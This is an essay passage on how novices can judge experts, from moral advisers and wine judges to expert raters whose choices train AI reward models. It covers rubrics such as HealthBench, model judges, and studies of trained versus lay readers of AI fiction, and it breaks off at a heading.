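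Nguyen argues that people on an island have to use their own judgment to choose experts, so people with different judgment will choose different experts. Arch-conservatives and ultra-liberals can't settle an argument about health care by consulting a moral expert, because they will disagree about whom to consult. Agreeing on a list of experts might not help either. Nguyen expects that libertarians and progressives could agree about who counts as an economist and still rank the economists differently.

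Suppose one person is right about 70 percent of moral questions, another is right about 30 percent, and each thinks that he or she is the one who is usually right. Both judge an adviser by how often she agrees with them. She is in fact right 80 percent of the time, and she agrees with the first person on 62 questions out of 100 and with the second on 38. Both apply the method carefully, but the first concludes that she is usually right and the second that she is usually wrong. Neither can show the other who is mistaken without settling some of the moral questions on which they disagree.

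Nguyen considers this problem insurmountable, although a smaller community with similar moral views could license experts for its own purposes. People with very different values do accept common authorities, such as courts and prize juries, but often as a fair way to end a dispute, which doesn't require them to think the verdict is correct. A novelist who loses a prize can accept the result and still think the jury chose the wrong book. A public licence in Nguyen's sense would have to give her a reason to think the jury was right.

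### Runaway echo chambers

What worries Nguyen most is what happens to people whose judgment is bad from the start. A racist may choose an even more fanatical racist as his moral guide. A man who admires pick-up artists may take advice from people who encourage him to lie and manipulate, and he will come to admire them more. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber, and says that a person risks falling into one when three conditions hold:

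1. She relies on experts to check and reinforce her own abilities and beliefs.
2. She uses those same abilities and beliefs to decide who the experts are.
3. She has no check on her own failures, or the experts', that is independent of her own expertise.

The table shows how this could happen. If Evelyn is right only 30 percent of the time, the adviser who agrees with her most is right only 20 percent of the time. If she adopts his opinions, her accuracy will fall to 20 percent too. When she then looks for another adviser, someone who is right 10 percent of the time will agree with her on about 74 percent of questions, more than any better adviser would. She becomes less accurate at each step, and more confident because her advisers keep agreeing with her.

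Nguyen's echo chambers differ from the more familiar kind because they need no manipulation or laziness. People can fall into one while conscientiously looking for advice and comparing it with what they know. In Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's account of the familiar kind, Rush Limbaugh and Fox News manipulated their audiences into distrusting other sources of information, and some listeners preferred reassurance to truth. Many of the false claims Jamieson and Cappella discuss also concern subjects like medicine and climate, where outsiders can make some checks, whereas people on an island have no such checks.

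Refusing to select one's advisers doesn't seem to help. Bert Baumgaertner used computer models to study people who let everyone influence them, not just those they consider reliable. Their beliefs improved only under the implausible assumption that more confident people are more often correct. Otherwise, the most firmly held opinions spread. Nguyen concludes that if there are true cognitive islands, runaway echo chambers are inevitable for people with deeply flawed judgment.

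That conclusion may be too strong, because few people are equally bad at judging everything. Suppose a woman is right about 80 percent of questions concerning honesty but only 30 percent of those concerning race. She will agree with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time on both subjects about 68 percent of the honesty questions and 38 percent of the race questions. If she asks equally many questions on each subject, she will agree with this adviser 53 percent of the time overall, and with an adviser who is right only 20 percent of the time on both subjects 47 percent of the time. This gives her a slight reason to choose the better adviser, and a much stronger one if she judges them mainly by their answers about honesty. But if she cares most about race and judges them by their answers about that, she is in real danger of choosing the worse one.

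Moral opinions also often depend on facts, some of which outsiders can check. Nguyen says that no other field seems to depend on moral results, so people can't confirm that someone is a moral expert in the way they confirm that physicists know about particles. Still, if a racist's adviser supports his opinions with claims about crime that turn out to be invented, even someone who shares his values has a reason to distrust him. Getting the facts wrong repeatedly would count against him, although getting them right wouldn't show that he was wise.

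### Wine judges and the same wine

A novice can also check whether a supposed expert is consistent. If a judge gives a wine a gold medal and then gives it bronze when tasting it again without knowing it is the same wine, the novice can see that something has gone wrong, even if she can't tell whether the wine deserves gold.

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested how consistently judges scored the same wine. The test ran from 2005 to 2008, with between 65 and 70 judges a year. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines without being told that three of the samples came from the same bottle. About 10 percent of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold, and the rest fell in between. Judges tended to be more consistent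 about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

Wine judges may still have some skill despite these results. Tasting 30 wines in a row is hard, and a wine may taste different after a sweet one than after a dry one. The finding about disliked wines suggests that many judges can reliably pick out a bad wine even if they can't reliably separate silver from gold. But a shopper who pays extra for a gold medal is relying on a distinction that many judges didn't make consistently.

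The California State Fair ran the competition, and its officials cooperated with the study. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), judges there could taste 150 or more wines in a day, and the fair planned to cut this to as few as 75 to reduce fatigue. The fair was also using the data to remove judges who were inconsistent year after year. People can apply that rule without having a good palate, so it comes fairly close to the uncontroversial check that McGrath found missing in morality. It can disqualify a judge, but it can't show that the remaining judges have good taste.

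### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested moral judgment in a way similar to giving people the same wine twice. They gave different people the same moral cases in different orders. If trained philosophers have stable, well-founded opinions about these cases, the order shouldn't affect their judgments much.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared how professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers judged moral cases, including the two trolley cases that Fileva mentions. In Switch, someone can divert a runaway boxcar, and in Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who see Push first tend to condemn pushing the man and then judge Switch similarly. People who see Switch first often approve of flipping the switch but still condemn pushing the man. The effect of order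 was about as large for philosophers as for non-philosophers.

The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to saving others than as a side effect of doing so. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 percent of those who saw Push first. The study also included pairs of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and another who is equally reckless but harms nobody. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the paired cases differently, but only 28 percent did when the order of both encouraged people to treat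 them alike. Among those with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

These philosophers may have answered carelessly or never made up their minds about the cases. Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

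Among all respondents who saw Switch and Push, 24 percent gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 percent did so when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. Participants told to reflect took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the problem, had a stable opinion or were experts on it. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent gave Switch the same rating as the other case when Switch came first, and 56 percent when it came second. This shift looks larger than other philosophers', but the group had only 99 people and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

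The study also tested the effect of wording. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In the first such case they saw, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned lives saved, and 79 percent did when it mentioned deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 percent.

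In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. That result didn't recur in the new study, where 59 percent endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second. This matters because the 2012 result was much less open than the ratings to an obvious objection, that people may reasonably learn something from the first case and judge the next one differently. Everyone had seen all the cases before answering the question about the doctrine, but they gave their first rating before seeing the second case. Still, it is hard to believe that many professors of ethics learned something new about the trolley problem from reading one version of it.

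Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more encouraging results when they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The average effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one case, a man could make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, but this wording had no significant effect on the philosophers' answers. However, wording did affect the philosophers' answers to a choice like the one about the disease.

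A novice can learn less about a particular philosopher from these studies than she can about a particular wine judge from Hodgson's. Hodgson gave the same judge the same wine several times, so the fair could see which judges were inconsistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared groups who had seen the cases in different orders. The change from 24 to 45 percent means that at least a fifth of respondents would have compared the cases differently if the order had been reversed, but it doesn't show which ones, and most may have answered the same way in either order. The trolley problem is also unusually contrived, so someone who wavers over it might still give steady advice about a friend's marriage.

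### Why consistency is not accuracy

If a judge gives the same wine a medal on one occasion and no medal on another, and the wine hasn't changed, at least one of her verdicts is wrong. If she judges 100 wines twice each and contradicts herself on 32, at least 32 of her 200 verdicts are wrong. An observer can therefore tell, without tasting anything, that she is right at most 84 percent of the time.

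Consistency doesn't guarantee expertise. If a judge is right with probability *e* on each tasting, and her mistakes on different occasions are independent, she will repeat her verdict with probability *e*² + (1 − *e*)². A judge who is right 80 percent of the time will repeat her verdict 68 percent of the time, and so will one who is right 20 percent of the time. A judge with a fixed prejudice may be more consistent than either. Someone who gives every wine a gold medal is perfectly consistent, as is someone who always prefers the sweetest. A committed racist may give the same verdict regardless of the order or wording of the questions.

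A tester can catch a judge who gives every wine gold by checking that she rates different wines differently, as well as that she rates the same wine consistently. This won't catch a judge who loves sweetness, because she reliably responds to a real difference between the wines. Adding more judges may not expose her either. Averaging their verdicts reduces the effect of fatigue and chance, but if they all have the same weakness for sweet wine, they will agree closely and still be wrong. For the same reason, agreement among the experts who rate AI outputs doesn't prove that their ratings are right.

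A restaurant owner with no palate could still use these tests to hire a wine buyer. She could pour each candidate several wines, repeat some without saying so, and reject anyone who kept contradicting himself. If the two best candidates were equally consistent, but one always preferred sweet wines and the other dry, she couldn't learn which had better taste by pouring more wine, though she could at least find out which kind her customers order.

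## How an expert's rating becomes a training signal for AI

A company that trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, is often in the restaurant owner's position. Its engineers may be poor judges of fiction or medical advice, so they hire expert raters, people with professional training who score or compare a model's outputs for pay. The engineers then have to turn the raters' verdicts into something a computer can use. If the company hires a novelist to compare stories, her verdict typically goes through five steps:

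1. The novelist reads two stories that a language model wrote for the same request, and picks the better one.
2. The company stores the request, the two stories and a mark showing which one she picked.
3. Engineers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any story a score. The scores predict which of two stories a rater would pick.
4. The language model writes many more stories and the reward model scores them. The engineers adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to write stories that score well.
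5. A manager reads that the new version's stories beat the old version's 64 percent of the time, and decides whether to release it.

Only the first step, the novelist's choice of a story, requires a first-hand judgment. She may have picked the story for its ending, but the company's record shows only that she picked it. From then on her verdict works like pure testimony, and people can rely on it without having read the stories.

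Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It became standard after 2022, when OpenAI used comparisons made by hired labellers to train a language model to follow instructions better. The labellers were mostly general contractors, not novelists or doctors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) still calls the method dominant, but describes rapid growth in methods that train models on written criteria, either alongside comparisons or instead of them.

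### From choices to scores

Engineers usually turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two stories have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and the higher-scoring story's chance rises as the gap between the scores grows. During training, engineers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

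Suppose that 70 out of 100 novelists prefer A. The best-fitting scores give A a 70 percent chance of winning, so the gap between them is

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Only the gap between the two scores affects how well they fit the choices. Scores of 5 and 4.15 fit exactly as well as −3 and −3.85, so the choices don't show whether either story is any good.

They also don't show why the novelists disagreed. Perhaps every novelist finds the stories close and would pick A 70 percent of the time. Or perhaps 70 of them belong to a school that values plain prose and always pick A, while the other 30 value ornament and always pick B. The gap is 0.85 in both cases, because the formula uses only the proportion of choices for each story. In the first case nobody much minds which kind of story the language model writes, but in the second, training it to score well gives readers who share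 the smaller school's taste the story they like less every time.

The company could tell the two cases apart by showing each novelist the same pair twice, as the California State Fair did with wine. Novelists who only lean towards A would repeat their choice about 58 percent of the time, while members of the two schools would always repeat it. But the company would have to pay for the second reading and record who chose what.

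Groups of novelists with different tastes can make choices among three stories that no set of scores fits. Suppose that 40 novelists rank the stories A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and the last 30 rank them C, A, B. Then 70 prefer A to B and 70 prefer B to C, yet 60 prefer C to A. If the company collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are nearly equal and give A only a 53 percent chance of beating B. An engineer who checked these scores against the comparisons would notice the poor fit, but one who looked only at the scores would conclude that the novelists had little preference among the stories, when in fact each had a firm ranking.

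### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, records some of the reasons that a bare choice leaves out. Experts write down what a good answer should contain, and a person or a model checks the answer against each item. In the simplest version that Shan and Shao describe, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, works this way. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, and 262 physicians took part. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The points range from −10 to +10, and the grader is usually GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model.

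Suppose a man writes that his chest has hurt since the morning. A physician gives an answer 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 4 for asking what medicines he takes, and −6 for stating a diagnosis as certain. One answer tells him to call an ambulance because he is definitely having a heart attack, and another only asks about his medicines. Both score 4, though a physician who read them would hardly call them equally good. The physician who set the points could have prevented this by choosing different ones, but only if she had foreseen the problem.

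Writing a rubric takes first-hand judgment, because the physician has to understand what would make an answer good and why. But she writes it before the model produces the answers to be scored, so she may never judge any of them herself.

The HealthBench team also had physicians mark whether answers met certain criteria, so that it could compare their marks with each other and with GPT-4.1's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed about 22.5 percent of the combinations. Because 77 percent of their marks were "met", even two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about only 35 percent of the time.

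Borgohain and Mariathas also cite the HealthBench team's finding that agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians on macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. So GPT-4.1 matches a physician's marks about as well as another physician does.

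Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks. Physicians disagreed about 28 percent of the time when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but only about 13 percent of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce the disagreement, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in it. No physician marked the same case twice, so, as with the novelists' choices, we can't tell whether the physicians hold firm and opposed opinions or often contradict themselves.

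Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, and models now write many of these rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) used machine-written criteria for 1,204 HealthBench conversations to train a small model, then scored its answers to 500 other conversations against physicians' criteria. The model scored higher than one trained with rubrics from an earlier automatic method. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared machine-drafted rubrics with versions that physicians had revised. Training with the revised rubrics raised one HealthBench score from 46.9 to 51.0 but lowered one score on another medical test from 85.3 to 81.7. The revisions seem to have helped, but one would expect training on physician-edited criteria to raise HealthBench scores, because HealthBench measures how well answers meet physicians' criteria.

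### What experts can put into words

A rubric helps only if experts can say what they are looking for. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can convey a criterion to another. The first model labeled a set of texts by some criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw only the texts and labels, and wrote down the criterion it inferred. The first model then applied this written criterion to new texts, and the researchers checked whether the labels matched those produced with the original criterion.

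They did this for 1,270 criteria in fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes, and estimated how far the results would improve with more capable models. For 321 criteria, the match was already about as good as the test allowed. These tended to concern local patterns, such as how a joke's setup leads to its punchline. For another 884, the match was still improving as models became more capable. Many of these concerned a whole text, such as whether a story's imagined world is coherent. For the remaining 65, the match levelled off below the required level. These often depended on who wrote a text and for whom, as with a comic's voice or a community's in-jokes. Giving the models examples barely helped, and GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, didn't reach the required level on any of the 65.

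Still, people apply many of those 65 criteria fairly consistently. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76 percent of those. For instance, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark joke is aimed at. But among the criteria outside those 65 that had been studied this way, people agreed poorly on about half, including how funny a joke is. So how easily a criterion can be conveyed between models doesn't always match how consistently people apply it.

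The study measured how well models convey criteria to each other, not how well experts convey them to models. A wrong criterion also counts as a success if the second model can recover it. So a novelist may not be able to write down the 321 criteria in a way that lets a model apply them as she would.

These results don't address Sibley's older argument that no list of a work's features guarantees its merit. Even if every model can detect a surprise ending, a surprise improves some jokes and spoils others. But to score jokes with a rubric, someone has to give the surprise a fixed number of points before knowing which joke it will be in.

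This is a smaller problem for medicine, where many criteria apply to only one conversation. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, physicians had written about 85 percent of the criteria to apply to just one conversation. Telling a man with chest pain to call an ambulance is nearly always right, whatever else the answer contains. It is much harder to say in advance what would make a story good. Isenberg's critic was looking at El Greco's painting when she praised its wavelike outline.

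### Models that judge in the experts' place

Developers can also skip the rubric and use a model judge, which they train or prompt to give verdicts on outputs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests such judges on stories posted to a Reddit forum for short fiction. Each of its 2,480 test pairs contains two stories written for the same prompt, and the one with clearly more upvotes counts as better. The more popular story was always posted later, so its lead didn't come from being visible for longer. Reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs picked the more popular story 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges that were only prompted, did so 73 percent of the time.

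These verdicts came from ordinary readers, so LitBench measures how well a model can match popular taste rather than a novelist's. The trained judge also did worse on stories by AI systems. When 46 paid readers compared the stories it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, they chose the higher-scored story 57 percent of the time and the lower-scored one 41 percent.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance and its partners, comes closer to expert judgment. Eleven annotators experienced in evaluating creative writing trained for eight hours, then rated stories, poems and other pieces by language models. The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better.

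Standard reward models picked the annotators' favourite 52.7 percent of the time on average, and prompted judges 53.9 percent, both little better than chance. One model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8 percent on the English pairs. But two others of the same type scored between 50 and 63 percent, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain its success. In LitBench, making trained judges reason first lowered their best accuracy from 78 to about 74 percent.

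The standard reward models may have failed partly because of how they were trained. One of the four was built to judge mathematics, and none had been trained on these annotators' choices, whereas Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on the same kind of votes they tested them on. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tried newer prompted judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. The judges were right between 51 and 64 percent of the time. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2 from 53 to 57 percent but made almost no difference for the others. Stronger models released since then may do better.

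### Whether a model's verdict is testimony

When a reward model scores story A above story B, it isn't obvious whether the company has received testimony that A is better or only a prediction of what a rater would say.

Engineers train a reward model to reproduce raters' choices and judge it by how well it does so. If the raters were snobs, a perfect reward model would favour whatever snobs like. Its score is therefore more like a forecast of a jury's decision than a juror's opinion. Someone who gives testimony also vouches for what she says, and others can blame her if she was careless or lied, but nobody can sensibly blame a reward model in that way.

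However, a person can learn to judge by imitation. A trainee wine taster first tries to match her teacher's rankings, and eventually gives opinions of her own. Some model judges also output reasons that a reader can check against the story. Human raters, too, sometimes predict what someone else would prefer. A novelist who wants more work from the company may pick the story she thinks the company would prefer.

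The prompts that Fein and colleagues tried show that it can be hard to tell a verdict from a prediction. Some asked a model which of two stories was better, while others asked which would get more upvotes on Reddit. In both cases the model answered with a single letter. The researchers then kept whichever prompt matched readers' votes most often, so if they kept one that asked for the model's own verdict, they did so because its answers predicted other people's verdicts.

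"Prediction" seems the better description for a reward model. A prompted judge is a less clear case, particularly if its reasons hold up when someone reads the story. A company that relies on a prediction needs to know how good the raters are as well as how well the model matches them. Suppose that the novelist picks the better story in 80 pairs out of 100, and a model makes the same choice as she does in 78. If the model shares none of her 20 mistakes, it picks the better story in 98 pairs. If it shares all of them, it does so in only 58. The company can't tell from the 78 percent match where in that range the model falls.

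### When the score replaces what it stood for

By the last step, the manager sees only an average. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes what can happen to people in that position. A relative of his went on a long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. They had presumably bought the Fitbits to be healthier, and Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than opera or their friend's company.

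Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when a person who has or is developing rich or subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and that version takes over her practical reasoning. Simple numbers are tempting because they make decisions easier to reach and to justify to others. Nguyen doesn't count every use of a simple measure as value capture. Someone who chooses a measure, watches how it performs and changes it in the light of her fuller values still has what he calls "full reflective control".

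A company that starts out wanting its model to write good stories may end up wanting a higher score instead. This is value capture, and it differs from a fault in the score itself. In the data that Fein and colleagues collected, the preferred story was the longer of the pair about 65 percent of the time, and a reward model trained before they corrected for this strongly favoured long stories. A language model trained to score well with that reward model would probably have learned to pad its stories. Padding of that kind would have been a technical failure, and the researchers caught the bias behind it. It would have been value capture if they had noticed the padding and no longer cared because the score was rising.

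Rubrics carry the same risk. Zheng and colleagues wrote a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria for each case and asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians found that these answers met only about 34 percent of the criteria. The language models tested met between 40 and 52 percent, although a different grader, GPT-5.1, marked most of those results. A busy doctor may leave out things that a patient doesn't need to hear, but an answer scores higher for including them when all 30 criteria have equal weight, so the models' higher scores may not mean that they gave better advice. Zheng and colleagues warn that their threshold for adequate coverage isn't a standard of clinical safety.

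Nguyen's argument doesn't show that AI developers are generally captured in this way. Many of them replace tests that have stopped being useful, which is a sign of reflective control. But to keep that control, someone has to compare the scores with what they are supposed to measure. Fein and colleagues did this by reading 50 pairs of stories from their data. The winners often had a twist or a clever joke, while some of the losers were dry or had too many characters to follow. A publisher who wanted quiet, slow fiction would learn from this that a high LitBench score wasn't what she was looking for, which she couldn't have learned from the 78 percent figure.

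## What studies of expert raters of AI outputs have found

A company that trains a model on a few novelists' choices assumes that other good judges would have chosen much the same. Researchers can test this by having several people judge the same outputs, and they can see what a judge's training adds by including people without it. Agreement varies a great deal. Trained writers have agreed fairly well about short passages of prose, but three psychiatrists using a shared rubric hardly agreed about advice to people in distress.

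### How researchers measure agreement

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this. If raters give the same verdict on a proportion *A* of items, and would do so on a proportion *C* by chance, given how often each verdict occurs, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. For the physicians who marked HealthBench answers, observed agreement (*A*) was about 0.775 and chance agreement (*C*) was about 0.65, so kappa was about 0.36.

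When raters give scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or from error. At 1, the raters agree exactly on every item. At 0, the scores give no information about how the items compare. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. The usual version counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, they rank the answers identically, but the correlation is only 0.67.

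### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had trained and untrained readers judge the same texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author. They received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of one passage, and wrote up to 450 words conveying the passage's content in that style. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

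In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs containing one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The writers, who did not judge their own work, made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

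Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which here divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the AI. These ratios make preferences look stronger than they are, because every choice of one excerpt is also a rejection of the other. If readers choose the AI with probability *p*, the ratio is

(*p* / (1 − *p*))².

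Trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI's excerpt as better written 58 percent of the time. The corresponding odds ratio was 1.87, which is easy to misread as a preference of nearly two to one. The table gives both figures. The percentages for prompted AI come from applying this formula to the odds ratios.

| Readers and type of AI text | Chose the AI for quality (odds ratio) | Kappa for quality | Chose the AI for style (odds ratio) | Kappa for style |
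|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted AI | 27% (0.13) | 0.41 | 29% (0.16) | 0.58 |
| General readers, prompted AI | 57% (1.82) | 0.08 | 51% (1.06) | 0.10 |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned AI | 58% (1.87) | 0.67 | 74% (8.16) | 0.54 |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 70% (5.42) | 0.12 | 80% (16.65) | 0.26 |

Trained writers strongly preferred human prose when the AI had only a prompt, while general readers thought the AI wrote slightly better. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its prose.

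General readers chose the fine-tuned AI's prose 70 percent of the time, but their kappa of 0.12 suggests that they leaned towards it by a similar margin in most pairs. The trained writers had a weaker preference overall but largely agreed about when the AI's excerpt was better. Their kappa of 0.67 means that two of them would choose the same excerpt about 84 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, agreement among the trained writers rose for quality but fell slightly for style, although Chakrabarty and colleagues say that it rose.

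These results don't show that readers would prefer an AI's imitation of Han Kang to her own writing. The human writers were also imitating another author's voice, and no passage was long enough to test a plot. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, so the results for fine-tuned AI come from only 30 excerpts, each paired with three human ones.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay readers, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports the judges' reasons. Lay readers often said an excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the characters' inner lives. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred some AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell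 good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise.

### Newer models and close reading

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with models from 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, but that figure doesn't separate trained readers from the rest. Even a careful repeat would apply only to one way of using a model. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work.

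Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, suited its context and seemed original. The human passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, and the models wrote their own versions from summaries.

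The main part of the study, which used older open models, found that rare sequences of words are a weak sign of creativity. About 91 percent of the writers' judgments in the rarest quarter were "not creative", and the writers sometimes admired plain phrases, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". They rated GPT-5's unusual description of someone murmuring "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" as unsuited to its context, though someone skimming for striking phrases might well have liked it.

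In the small follow-up with newer models, the odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. But each model wrote only five passages, and the *New Yorker* is a high standard for comparison.

Saakyan and colleagues report good agreement among their writers, with an average kappa of 0.78 for originality. They used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50 percent, because ordinary kappa can look very low when one verdict is rare. In this version, 0.78 means that two writers agreed about 89 percent of the time. But the writers called only 7 percent of expressions original, and two people who each picked 7 percent at random would agree about 87 percent of the time. Most of the agreement was therefore on expressions that neither writer called original, and the figure gives little reason to think the writers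 would pick out the same original ones.

### Whether readers explain the conflicting results

Some earlier studies found that lay readers liked AI poems better than those of famous poets, while others found that critics strongly preferred human stories. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that much of this conflict comes from real differences in what readers value. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. Business students preferred the AI's text in about 58 percent of comparisons, literature students in 23 percent, and two panels of literary experts in 13 and 2 percent.

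Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone. They start from the idea that a reader's opinion of a story is a weighted sum of its features:

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₇*x*₁₇.

Each *x* is the amount of a feature in the story, and each *w* is how much the reader cares about it. Suppose one story scores 8 for readability and 3 for variety of themes, and another scores 4 and 7. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and variety 0.3 rates the stories 6.5 and 4.9. A second reader with the weights reversed rates them 4.5 and 6.1. Two readers can therefore notice the same things and still prefer different stories.

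The researchers trained a more flexible model for each reader and recorded which features best predicted that reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, responded more to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The second, mostly experts, responded more to variety in themes and rhetoric and to the rhythm of the prose.

However, these groups also read different texts. The business students compared a small language model with average writers, whereas the experts compared larger models with *New Yorker* stories or with work by the novelist Patricio Pron. Stronger human writing could lower the AI's share even if all the readers had the same taste. The profiles may have a similar problem, because a feature can predict someone's choices only if the stories she reads differ in it. Only 13 of the 101 readers were on the expert panels. Chakrabarty and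 colleagues' results are better evidence that readers differ, because both of their groups judged the same pairs.

### Three psychiatrists and a rubric

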